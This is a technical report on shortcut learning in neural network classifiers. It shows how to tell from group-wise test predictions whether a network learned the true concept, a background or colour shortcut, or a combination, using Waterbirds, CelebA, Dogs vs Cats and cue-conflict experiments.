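# Which label a network learns when a shortcut predicts the label almost as well as the true concept

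## Why the training data can leave the label undecided

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A bird classifier, for example, labels a photograph "waterbird" or "landbird". Most image classifiers today are neural networks. Engineers collect examples with the right answers attached and adjust the network's numerical parameters until its outputs match, so the network ends up with a rule for telling the classes apart that nobody wrote. Shortcut learning occurs when this rule works on those examples for an unintended reason. If most of the waterbirds in the collection are in front of water, a network can do well by detecting the water.

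Such a network might classify by the bird, by the background, or by some combination of the two. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) found that their network used a combination and mostly predicted "waterbird" only when the image showed both a waterbird and a water background.

Some vocabulary is needed to state the problem exactly. A label, in the sense used here, is a function that takes any input and returns a class. The answer attached to a training photograph is the value of that function at a single input. A feature is a property of the input, and Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, require it to take exactly as many values as there are classes, so that each feature could serve as a label by itself. Training a network $f$ on $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ means changing its parameters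 so as to reduce the average loss

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is a number that grows as the output departs from the correct answer. Only the training inputs appear in this formula. Two functions that give the same outputs on all of them have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere.

The ground-truth label is the one the designer intends, here the kind of bird, and the core feature is the property that defines it. A shortcut feature, here the background, is correlated with the label in the training data but doesn't define it. The shortcut-only label is the one given by the shortcut feature alone, such as "waterbird" for every picture with water behind the bird. An example is aligned if its shortcut-only label agrees with its ground-truth label and conflicting if it disagrees. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa,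 Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) sorts examples more finely, into one group for each pairing of a ground-truth label with a value of the shortcut feature, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups.

Li and colleagues call a feature a shortcut only in relation to a particular model that wrongly relies on it. In this report, the term describes a feature of the data, whether or not a given network relies on it.

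*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) did much to popularise the term "shortcut learning". It applied the term to problems that researchers had studied as dataset bias, learning under covariate shift, anti-causal learning and the Clever Hans effect. It also drew a parallel with what psychologists call unintended cue learning, as when rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colour of its walls were in fact smelling the paint. The paper sorts decision rules into nested sets. Some of all possible rules fit the training data, some of those also work on new data from the same source, and only some of those still work when the data change. A shortcut works on new data from the same source but fails when the data change.

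### A thousand birds

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 950 of them. Four simple rules could be used to label the photographs. One uses only the bird, and another uses only the background. The "both" rule assigns the label "waterbird" only to a waterbird on water, and the "either" rule assigns it if the bird is a waterbird or the background is water.

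| Group | Photographs | Bird rule | Background rule | "Both" rule | "Either" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 475 | waterbird | waterbird | waterbird | waterbird |
| Waterbird on land | 25 | waterbird | landbird | landbird | waterbird |
| Landbird on water | 25 | landbird | waterbird | landbird | waterbird |
| Landbird on land | 475 | landbird | landbird | landbird | landbird |
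| Training accuracy | | 100% | 95% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

All four rules agree on 950 photographs. The bird rule and the background rule disagree on 50, and the bird rule and the "both" rule disagree on only 25. The bird rule therefore fits the training data best, but by a small margin. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Guessing at even odds gives a loss of 0.69 per photograph. A network that uses only the background, and gives 95% probability to the class it suggests, has an average loss of 0.20. The network can therefore remove more than two thirds of the loss without using the bird at all.

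A test set drawn in the same way does little to show which rule a network has learned. Among 1,000 new photographs about 50 will conflict, so a network that classifies backgrounds perfectly and ignores the birds scores about 95%. A network that ignores backgrounds and misidentifies one bird in twenty also scores about 95%. Scoring each group separately would distinguish the two networks, but each conflicting group has only about 25 photographs, so its measured accuracy has a standard error of up to ten percentage points. With 250 photographs in every group, the bird rule would score 100%, the "both" and "either" rules 75% and the background rule 50%.

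Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in their test set for this reason. Their standard network was 97.3% accurate on average, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, but only 60.0% accurate on its worst group.

### When no example conflicts

Now delete the 50 conflicting photographs. All four rules score 100%, and nothing in the remaining 950 favours one over another.

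Geirhos and colleagues trained a network with three fully connected layers to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of the image, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched shape, which showed that it had learned location. More data with the same layout could not have corrected this, because the shape and location rules always give the same answer on such pictures.

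Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, call this an ill-posed problem because many decision boundaries separate the training examples perfectly, and the designer needs outside information to choose one. They told the training procedure which feature to ignore. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) makes the shortcut correlate perfectly with the label in several standard benchmarks, trains a small set of functions whose predictions differ on unlabelled data, and then uses a little extra information to choose among them.

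When the training data leave the label undecided, an ordinary network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Inductive bias means all the assumptions built into the architecture and the training procedure. For example, Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut, because it applies the same small filters across the whole image.

A few conflicting examples can make a large difference. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained the same kind of network on bird pictures in which the background matched the bird either 95% or 100% of the time. Accuracy on the worst group was 73.8% with the conflicting examples and 38.4% without them. Even 38.4% is well above zero, which is what a network using only the background would score. The network started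 from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, which probably biased it somewhat towards using the bird.

### Using a feature and learning a label

A network can use the background without having learned the background label. Kirichenko and colleagues also showed their networks the test birds on a plain grey background. The network that had scored 73.8% on its worst group now scored 93.7%, and the one trained without any conflicting examples scored 94%. So both networks could recognise the birds, though the backgrounds had been causing many of the errors.

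The same paper helps explain how this is possible. It reports that the network's score for each class is roughly the sum of one part due to the bird and one due to the background. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the consequence, with a positive total meaning "waterbird".

- If the bird contributes +2 or −2 and the background +1 or −1, the background shifts every total, yet the answer always follows the bird.
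- Swap the two sizes, and the answer always follows the background.
- If each contributes +1 or −1 and a constant −0.5 applies to every picture, only a waterbird on water gets a positive total, which is the "both" rule.

The network uses the background in all of these cases, but it outputs a different label in each. We have to look at a real network's answers on conflicting examples to find out which label it has learned. Those answers are rarely all the same within a group, because the contributions vary from picture to picture.

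Accuracy on the training examples also can't show which label a network has learned. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network that got 60.0% of its worst test group right, though it had classified every training bird correctly in all four groups. Its training answers were the same as those of a network that had learned the ground-truth label perfectly.

A large network can do this by following a general pattern for most inputs and fitting the exceptions individually, which is loosely called memorising them. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied the size of a network that classified hair colour in photographs of faces, with a loss that gave rare groups extra weight. The smallest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% at test. Networks large enough to make no training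 errors misclassified more than 60% of the worst group at test. The paper's explanation is that training tends towards solutions that memorise fewer examples. In the thousand-bird set, a network that follows the background has only 50 photographs to memorise.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) illustrates an extreme case with a few points in a plane, where the correlation between the irrelevant feature and the class reverses at test time. A model that classifies every training point correctly misclassifies every test point, while a model that gets two training points wrong makes no test errors.

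For these reasons, this report uses "learned label" to mean the simple labelling rule that best matches the network's predictions on held-out examples, which are examples not used in training. Lim and colleagues call this rule the "shortcut label", but it can differ from the shortcut-only label, as it does for Waterbirds.

### The datasets

Five datasets recur in what follows. The proportions are those that Lim and colleagues give for their training sets.

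| Dataset | Task | Shortcut feature | Training proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 95% of each kind on the matching background |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender, among others | As found in the photographs; most blond people are women |
| Colored-MNIST | Handwritten digit 0–4 or 5–9 | Colour of the digit | Red for 95% of low digits and 5% of high ones |
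| Patched-MNIST | Handwritten digit 0–4 or 5–9 | A 3×3-pixel patch in the corner | Patch on 95% of low digits and 5% of high ones |
| Dogs vs Cats | Dog or cat | Colour of the fur | 95% of cats dark, 5% of dogs dark |

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds in 2019 by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto water scenes (ocean or lake) or land scenes (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from another. The training set has 4,795 images, and the smallest group is 56 waterbirds on land. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) lists 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water, which leaves 1,057 waterbirds on water. About 95% of each kind of bird therefore appears on its matching background, as designed. Kirichenko and colleagues give the same four counts but assign them to the wrong groups. In the test set, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds, with 2,255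 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each, according to *Out of Spuriousity*.

Waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the training images, so the rival rules' errors compare differently than in the thousand-bird example. The background rule misclassifies 240 training images and the "either" rule 184. The "both" rule misclassifies only 56, for an accuracy of 98.8%. It is by far the hardest of these rivals to distinguish from the ground truth on the training data, and it best describes the network of Lim and colleagues.

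CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, is more lopsided still. Its 162,770 training images comprise 71,629 women and 66,874 men who are not blond, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men, according to *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022). Gender alone predicts the label poorly here. Labeling every woman blond and every man not blond would be right only about 55% of the time, whereas labeling everyone not blond would be right 85% of the time. Gender is informative mainly for men, only 2% of whom are blond. A rule that labels only blond women as blond is therefore wrong only on the 1,387 blond men, less than 1% of the images. The standard test set is also unbalanced, with 180 blond men by the same paper's count.

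In the remaining three datasets, researchers planted the shortcut themselves and could set its strength. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) introduced the patched digits with a small blue square on 99% of one class and 1% of the other, a stronger correlation than the 95% and 5% in the table. Colored-MNIST exists in several versions, and Kim and colleagues' version has ten digit classes, each with a typical colour. The same group made cat and dog training sets that paired bright-furred dogs with dark-furred cats, or the reverse, with no exceptions, so these sets are fully ambiguous. In the table's version, 5% of the cats and 5% of the dogs break the pattern.

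## Reading the learned label from predictions, group by group

A network's predictions on held-out examples are the most direct evidence of which label it has learned. Training accuracy is less informative because it can reach 100% in every group whichever label the network has learned, as it did on Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023). Lim and colleagues worked from the test set.

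1. Train the network until it converges, then run it on a test set that has plenty of conflicting examples.
2. Sort the test examples into the four groups.
3. Record the share of each group that the network puts in class 1.
4. Assign to each group the class that most of its examples received.
5. Read the four assignments as a rule.

The last step always produces a rule. There are only 16 ways to assign two classes to four groups, and each has a short description in terms of the two features. Majority voting also guarantees that no other rule of this kind fits better. Let $p_g$ be the share of group $g$ that the network puts in class 1, $w_g$ the group's weight in the test set, and $r(g)$ the class, 1 or 0, that a rule gives to the group. The rule's match rate, meaning the share of predictions it gets right, is

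$$M(r) = \sum_g w_g\,\big[\,r(g)\,p_g + (1-r(g))(1-p_g)\,\big].$$

Each term is largest when $r(g)$ is the majority prediction in group $g$, whatever the weights. But even the best of the 16 rules can match the network's predictions poorly. If those predictions split 51 to 49 in every group, the procedure would return a rule that matched only 51% of them.

For the two datasets of digits, Lim and colleagues used the shortcut-only label as their "shortcut label" instead of applying this procedure. The small network they trained on those datasets had learned both the digits and the shortcut, and by the end of training its predictions matched the ground-truth label better than they matched the colour or the patch.

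### The rules for the three photograph datasets

The Waterbirds network was a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network that started from ImageNet weights. Lim and colleagues trained it five times. The table gives the average share of each test group that the network classified as "waterbird", with the spread they report across runs. The margin is the usual 95% margin for a share $p$ measured on $n$ images, $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.

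| Group | Test images | Predicted "waterbird" | Spread across runs | Margin from image count | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 642 | 92.7% | ±0.3 | ±2.0 | waterbird |
| Waterbird on land | 642 | 47.2% | ±1.4 | ±3.9 | landbird |
| Landbird on water | 2,255 | 24.0% | ±1.4 | ±1.8 | landbird |
| Landbird on land | 2,255 | 0.6% | ±0.1 | ±0.3 | landbird |

The network predicts "waterbird" for a majority of images only in the group of waterbirds on water, so the procedure returns the "both" rule. Changing the background from water to land lowers the share of "waterbird" predictions by 45 points for waterbirds and 23 points for landbirds. Changing the bird from a waterbird to a landbird lowers it by 69 points on water and 47 points on land. The network therefore depends heavily on both features, but more on the bird than on the background.

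On CelebA, the network learned the rule "blond and a woman". It predicted "blond" for 82.7% of blond women, 40.4% of blond men and 0.8% of men who are not blond. Lim and colleagues put its overall accuracy at about 95.1%. Combined with the test-set group counts in *Mind the GAP* (2024), this implies that it predicted "blond" for about 4% of women who are not blond.

In Dogs vs Cats, the network predicted "dog" for 93.8% of bright dogs, 93.8% of dark dogs, 77.4% of bright cats and 9.4% of dark cats. Dark cats were the only group it usually classified as cats. Fur colour changed the rate of "dog" predictions by 68 points for cats but had no effect for dogs.

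This last result almost certainly comes from a network trained from scratch, although Lim and colleagues describe their networks for real photographs as pretrained on ImageNet. In a separate comparison on Dogs vs Cats, they found that a pretrained network mostly followed the ground-truth label, since ImageNet contains cats and dogs, while a network trained from scratch followed the shortcut label. The network here classified three quarters of bright cats as dogs, which matches the behavior of the one trained from scratch. The Dogs vs Cats rule is therefore evidence about a network with no earlier knowledge of either animal, and it isn't directly comparable with the other two.

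### How well each rule matches the Waterbirds predictions

The match rate of the "both" rule follows from the table. The rule is right about a prediction of "waterbird" in the first group and about a prediction of "landbird" in the other three:

$$\frac{0.927\times 642 + 0.528\times 642 + 0.760\times 2255 + 0.994\times 2255}{5794} \approx 0.844.$$

The next table repeats the calculation for four rival rules and two other sets of weights. One set gives each group a weight of one quarter. The other weights the groups by their size in the training set, as Sagawa and colleagues do when they report average accuracy.

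| Candidate rule | Actual test set | Equal group weights | Training-set weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both" | 84.4% | 80.2% | 96.5% |
| Bird (ground truth) | 83.8% | 78.8% | 96.4% |
| Always "landbird" | 74.9% | 58.9% | 77.6% |
| Background | 64.1% | 67.2% | 94.5% |
| "Either" | 63.5% | 65.8% | 94.4% |

On the actual test set, a rule that always answers "landbird" matches the network almost 11 points better than the background rule does, mostly because 78% of the test images are landbirds. With equal weights, the constant rule comes last, 8 points below the background rule. A match rate of 75% is therefore unimpressive on this test set, and anyone who reports one should also give the match rate of the best constant rule.

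The order of the top two rules does not depend on the weights. The "both" rule and the ground-truth label differ only on waterbirds on land, so the gap between their match rates is that group's weight times the difference between 52.8% and 47.2%. Weighting the groups equally raises this group's weight from 11% to 25%, which widens the gap from 0.6 to 1.4 points. With training-set weights, the group's weight is about 1% and the gap nearly disappears. The background rule then also matches 94.5% of the predictions, even though it differs from them on three quarters of landbirds on water.

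Lim and colleagues report that about 83% of predictions match the "both" rule and about 82% match the ground truth, for every loss function they tried. On CelebA the corresponding figures are 95.3% and 95.1%. The 180 blond men in the test set account for that entire gap, which is about 34 of the 19,962 photographs. Gender alone would match about half of the predictions.

The result is much clearer for Dogs vs Cats. With equal weights, the "only dark cats are cats" rule matches 88.9% of the predictions, compared with 75.2% for the ground truth and 67.0% for fur colour alone. The evidence that the network learned a label different from both the true concept and the shortcut is therefore strongest for Dogs vs Cats and considerably weaker for Waterbirds.

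### Eighteen birds

The "both" rule for Waterbirds depends on one group, waterbirds on land, where the network's predictions were nearly evenly split. It classified about 303 of these 642 images as waterbirds. If it had classified about 19 more as waterbirds, the procedure would have returned the ground-truth label.

Whether 47.2% is reliably below one half depends on whether the result should generalise only to retrained networks or also to new test images. For retraining with the same test images, if the reported spread of 1.4 points is a standard deviation, five runs give a 95% interval of about 45.5% to 48.9% for the long-run average, which is entirely below 50%. If the spread is a standard error, the interval is about 43.4% to 51.0%, which includes 50%. For new test images, the sample of 642 adds a margin of error of up to 3.9 points, which is enough by itself to include 50%.

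Errors in the dataset make the majority even less certain. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that Waterbirds labels some landbirds as waterbirds because their species names resemble those of other species. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports three affected species. They are probably the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee, which a species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still labels as waterbirds. The same list correctly labels the Green-tailed Towhee as a landbird.

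When a network classifies a towhee in a forest as a landbird, the prediction is correct, but the table counts it as evidence for the "both" rule. The underlying photograph collection covers 200 species, so the test set has about 29 images of each and about 43 images of the three mislabelled species on land. If the network classified all 43 as landbirds, removing them would leave 303 "waterbird" predictions among 599 birds, or 50.6%. That is a rough upper limit. The training labels had the same errors, so the network has probably learned to classify some of these birds as waterbirds, which would make the corrected share lower.

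Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues corrected the labels, removed pictures whose backgrounds already contained other birds, and trained a larger network, a ResNet-50, in the ordinary way. It classified 80.8% of its worst group correctly, compared with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported. Some of that improvement may not come from the corrections, since Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 73.8% with a standard network, and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports 74.9% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on a training set with the original group counts.

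If a network classifies more than half of every group correctly, the majority prediction is correct in every group, so the procedure must return the ground-truth label. It would do so for all of these ResNet-50s. The "both" rule is therefore a finding about Lim and colleagues' ResNet-18 under their training settings, and doesn't hold for all networks trained on Waterbirds.

CelebA's blond men are less evenly split. The network predicts "blond" for 40.4% of the 180 photographs, with a 95% interval of about 33% to 48% based on the number of images. However, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that CelebA's attribute labels are known to be inconsistent and sometimes wrong. If the dataset labels some men with light brown hair as blond and the network disagrees, those disagreements count towards the "blond and a woman" rule.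 About 17 more "blond" predictions would split the group evenly.

### A preference for the commoner class

A network could also produce the Waterbirds table without detecting the combination of a waterbird and water. As in the earlier example with invented numbers, separate contributions from the bird and the background produce the "both" rule if a constant favours "landbird". The network could have learned such a constant because most of its training images show landbirds.

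The shares allow a rough check. Convert each into log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero at 50% and negative below it. For the four groups, in the order of the table, the values are 2.54, −0.11, −1.15 and −5.06. Each is exactly the sum of four parts:

- a constant of −0.95, the same for every group;
- +2.16 for a waterbird or −2.16 for a landbird;
- +1.64 for water or −1.64 for land;
- −0.31 if the bird and the background match, or +0.31 if they don't.

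The last part is small, so simple addition describes the table fairly well. Without the constant, the shares predicted "waterbird" become 97%, 70%, 45% and 2%, and majority voting gives the ground-truth label.

So the "both" rule appears only because of the constant. The constant is about as large as the class frequencies would suggest, since the training set has 1,113 waterbirds and 3,682 landbirds, which gives log-odds of −1.20 for waterbirds. Lim and colleagues had removed the constant term from the network's final layer, but the constant could still come from the class frequencies, because a network can make up for the missing term with internal features that are active in every picture.

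The calculation describes group averages, so it can't show how the network computes its answers, but it does show that the same four shares fit two accounts. In the first, the network has learned to require both features. In the second, it recognises birds fairly well but gives the background too much weight and leans towards the more common class. The accounts predict different results after training on a new set with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds and the same 95% correlation. If the second is right, the network should now label most waterbirds on land as waterbirds. A test that needs no retraining is to lower the score the network needs to answer "waterbird" and rebuild the table at each setting. If the network labels most images correctly in all four groups over a range of settings, it only appeared to follow the "both" rule because of where the threshold was set.

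Blond people are only 15% of the CelebA training set, so the same doubt applies there. It doesn't apply to Dogs vs Cats, because cats must be half of the training images. The rule found for that dataset is wrong only about bright cats, which are 5% of the cats. Lim and colleagues report that the rule is 97.5% accurate on the training data, so bright cats are 2.5% of all the images. The network still used colour for cats and not for dogs, even though neither class was more common.

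### The same birds or different ones each time

An average of 47.2% over five runs can come from very different behaviour. At one extreme, every run classifies the same 303 birds as waterbirds and the same 339 as landbirds. The network then follows a rule that separates birds within the group. For instance, it might recognise ducks on any background but rely on the background for gulls. At the other extreme, every bird has a 47% chance of being classified as a waterbird in any given run. All five runs would then agree on only about 6% of the birds, and neither "waterbird" nor "landbird" would describe what the network had learned about this group.

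The spread between runs doesn't distinguish these cases. In the second case, chance alone would make the group's share vary by about 2 points from run to run. The reported spread of 1.4 points is compatible with that, but with only five runs it is also compatible with a much smaller true spread. Distinguishing the cases requires keeping the predictions for each image and counting how often the runs agree. This takes no further training, since the five networks already exist.

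Some evidence suggests that the kind of bird matters within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* made a version of Waterbirds in which all waterbirds on land were waterfowl during training and seabirds at test time. LISA, a training method designed to cope with shortcuts, had a worst-group accuracy of 89.2% on the original dataset and 79.1% on the altered one. Group DRO, another such method, rose slightly, from 90.6% to 91.7%. The paper attributes this rise to the mislabelled species. With the labels corrected, Group DRO reached 94.1% on the original mix of birds, so the change of species did lower its accuracy. These methods differ from ordinary training, but the same problem applies there, because the share for a group is an average over whichever species are in it.

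A useful report of a group-wise analysis would therefore give:

- the share predicted as class 1 in every group, with the number of test examples and an interval;
- how far separately trained networks agree on individual examples;
- the match rates of the leading rules, with the weights used, beside that of the best constant answer.

If a group's interval includes 50%, it also helps to call the group split instead of forcing it into a class. The Waterbirds network would then have learned "waterbird" for waterbirds on water and "landbird" for all landbirds, with waterbirds on land left undecided. This description is less tidy than the "both" rule, but the predictions support all of it. The table grows quickly with more features, since three two-valued features already allow 256 rules. Experiments with several competing cues therefore need a more compact design.

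*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) shows how much a full table can add. It tested a Waterbirds classifier based on image segments, using 1,000 test pictures in three versions.

| Accuracy by group | Whole image | Bird only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 97.6% | 88.7% | 90.6% |
| Landbird on water | 70.5% | 78.1% | 30.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 77.0% | 84.1% | 34.5% |
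| Waterbird on water | 98.2% | 89.3% | 97.3% |

With the whole image, most predictions are correct in every group. With only the background, the predictions mostly follow the background rule, so the classifier can use the background when it has nothing else. Removing the background makes the classifier more accurate on both conflicting groups and less accurate on both aligned groups, as expected if it normally combines bird and background. The classifier's own segments were used to separate the bird from the background, so the "bird only" column is only as reliable as those segments. This classifier makes most of its errors on landbirds on water, whereas the ResNet-18 did worst on waterbirds on land.

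### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

Most papers on shortcuts don't publish the whole table, only the average accuracy and the worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any group. The network of Lim and colleagues has a worst-group accuracy of 47.2%. This measure is useful for exposing failures that the average hides, but it can't identify the rule behind them. On Waterbirds, a network scores 0% on its worst group if it perfectly follows the background rule, the "both" rule or the "either" rule, or if it always answers "landbird".

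Knowing the average accuracy as well as the worst-group accuracy only sometimes narrows the possibilities. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* reports average accuracy on the test set without weighting groups by their share of the training set, because some of its training sets lack groups that appear at test time. Its ordinarily trained network scored 93.6% on average and 74.9% on its worst group. The worst group must be one of the small waterbird groups, because 74.9% accuracy on either landbird group would have limited the average to about 90%.

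When the same paper removed all conflicting examples from training, worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4% and average accuracy to 68.4%. Suppose the network classified about 98% of the aligned examples correctly. The two published numbers then fit either of two rules, depending on which group was worst. If it was waterbirds on land, the network must have classified about 40% of landbirds on water correctly, and its majority prediction in each group follows the background rule. If it was landbirds on water, the network must have classified about 58% of waterbirds on land correctly, and its majority predictions follow the "either" rule.

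The paper also reports results for CLIP, a general-purpose model that matches images with text, without training it on the birds. CLIP scored 60.0% on average and 31.5% on its worst group. A program that ignored the picture and answered "landbird" at random 68.5% of the time would get 31.5% of the waterbirds and 68.5% of the landbirds right, for an average of 60.3%. CLIP's two scores alone therefore don't show that it uses the picture, though it surely does.

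Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, treat low worst-group accuracy as the sign of shortcut reliance. They had a language model rewrite film reviews so that most positive reviews were in Gen Z slang and most negative ones in Shakespearean English, then trained classifiers to detect the sentiment. When the style matched the sentiment 90% of the time, two classifiers each had an overall accuracy of about 90%, but the one based on the language model BERT got about 27% of its worst group right, and the one based on GPT-2 got almost none right. The overall figure presumably comes from data in which style and sentiment still mostly agreed, because if the four combinations of style and sentiment were equally common, a score near zero in one would limit the average to about 75%.

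Kasa and colleagues argue that the GPT-2 classifier relied on style, rather than simply being bad at reading Shakespearean English. If it were bad at reading Shakespearean English, they point out, it should do badly on both positive and negative Shakespearean reviews, not just those where the style conflicts with the sentiment. This sensible check requires measuring accuracy on at least two groups.

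A group can also be hard for reasons unrelated to any shortcut, such as poor image quality or rare species. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) accounts for this by training a second model on balanced data. For CelebA, the first training set had 4,975 images in each of two groups and only 25 in each of the other two. The second had 2,500 images in each of three groups and 1,374 in the fourth, which had too few images to reach 2,500. If the first model does much worse than the second on its worst group, the difference is due to the imbalance in the training data, not the difficulty of the images. For the Waterbirds table, a ResNet-18 trained on evenly mixed backgrounds would similarly show how many of the 339 misclassified waterbirds on land are hard to recognise against any background.

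## Scoring a network against rival labels

One way to compare several features is to score the same predictions on the same test images against different sets of labels. The researcher labels every image by each candidate rule, then computes the network's accuracy under each set of labels, as in the match rates for Waterbirds.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* to compare up to four features ("cues") at once. They modelled the experiment on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a clinical test of how easily people switch from one sorting rule to another.

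### When every cue fits the training data

Suppose there are $K$ cues, each with $L$ values numbered 1 to $L$. The possible combinations form a grid of $L^K$ cells. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks only on the $L$ cells along the diagonal, where every cue's value has the same number, and used that number as the label. If the cues are colour and shape, for example, every red object might be a square, every green one an ellipse and every blue one a triangle. Each cue then predicts the label perfectly, as location and shape did for the stars and moons.

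The test images come from the whole grid. The unbiased accuracy for cue $k$ is the average, over all cells, of the probability that the network's answer equals the value of that cue:

$$\mathrm{acc}_k(f) = \frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_K}\Pr\big[f(X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}) = i_k\big].$$

Here $X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}$ is a random image from one cell. (The paper prints the exponent as a small $k$, but an average over every cell needs $K$.)

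A network that matches one cue perfectly scores exactly $1/L$ on every other cue, so no network can match two perfectly. For example, if its answer always equals the number of the colour, it agrees with the shape only in cells where colour and shape have the same number, and those are $1/L$ of the grid.

One image can separate the candidates if each cue points to a different class. If "small" goes with class 1, "triangle" with class 2 and "blue" with class 3, the network's answer to a small blue triangle shows which cue it used for that image. This needs at least as many classes as cues, because with two classes and three cues, at least two cues always point to the same class.

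Scores between $1/L$ and 100% are harder to interpret. For two cues with two values each, unbiased accuracy is the match rate with all groups weighted equally. By this measure, the Waterbirds network of Lim and colleagues scores 78.8% for the bird and 67.2% for the background. A network that followed the "both" rule or the "either" rule would score 75% for both the bird and the background, as would one that chose at random whenever the two disagree. A short list of scores therefore can't identify a rule that combines cues unless the researcher adds that rule to the candidates.

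### Colour, ethnicity and an unlisted cue

Scimeca and colleagues first used DSprites, a collection of simple shapes on a black background, and added colours to it. Their cues were colour, scale, shape and orientation. Each had three values, which gives 81 possible combinations, and the training set covered three of them. They trained a fully connected network, a 20-layer ResNet and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They repeated each experiment from ten random starting points.

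All three kinds of network scored near 100% on colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored about 33% on everything else, as the proposition predicts. The ResNet followed colour less strictly and also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour from the cues, scale became the preferred cue and the ranking of the rest stayed the same.

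The second dataset was UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, with ethnicity, gender and age as two-valued cues. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, though none dominated as colour had. A network trained to judge age would probably rely on ethnicity instead if the two were paired in the training data.

On UTKFace the networks classified new images from the diagonal cells almost perfectly, but no single one of the three cues accounted for that accuracy. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. That is plausible, but a mixture of the listed cues could produce the same result. A network that took a majority vote of ethnicity, gender and age would classify every diagonal image correctly and would match each cue in six of the eight cells, scoring 75% on each.

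The predictions within a cell can help separate these explanations. If a network's answer depends only on the three listed cues, it gives every photograph in a cell the same answer. If the answers vary within a cell, and separately trained networks give matching answers for each photograph, some other property is involved, such as hairstyle or lighting.

### Explaining the order by complexity

Scimeca and colleagues argue that networks prefer colour because it is simple. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a cue, they take the complexity of the simplest model that reproduces the cue's labels with little error:

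$$K(p_{Y|X}) = \min_{\mathcal{L}(f;X,Y)<\delta} K(f),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\delta$ a small number. Nobody can compute this quantity in general, so they counted parameters instead. They trained ResNets of various widths and recorded the smallest that got less than 1% of the training images wrong. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, 273,000 parameters weren't enough. This is the order in which the ResNet preferred the cues.

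To connect complexity with training, they use an earlier theoretical result about networks with randomly chosen parameters. The probability that such a network computes the function $f$ is at most roughly $2^{-aK(f)+b}$, where $a>0$ and $b$ are constants that don't depend on $f$. Simple functions therefore take up much more of the parameter space, so training is more likely to end at one of them.

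Two experiments support this account. In the first, the researchers trained networks to follow a particular cue, shifted their parameters by varying amounts and trained them again. The colour networks returned to colour even after large shifts, while the networks for the other three cues gradually switched to colour. Colour solutions survived the largest shifts, followed by shape, scale and orientation, which matches the order of preference except that shape and scale are swapped. In the second experiment, the researchers connected a colour solution to an orientation solution by a path of parameters along which the diagonal loss stayed near zero. The networks along most of that path followed colour.

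The complexity estimates cover only four cues from one dataset, and they come from the same family of networks whose preference they are supposed to explain. A parameter count for a ResNet measures how easily a ResNet can represent a cue, which may not be simplicity in a more general sense. The design also makes every cue equally predictive, so it isolates the preference for simple cues but can't show how networks trade simplicity against a slightly better fit to the data.

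### Conflict accuracy and shortcut-choice rate

Unbiased accuracy includes aligned examples, on which the candidate labels agree. Two other measures use only conflicting examples. Conflict accuracy is the share of these examples to which the network assigns the ground-truth label, and the shortcut-choice rate is the share to which it assigns the shortcut-only label.

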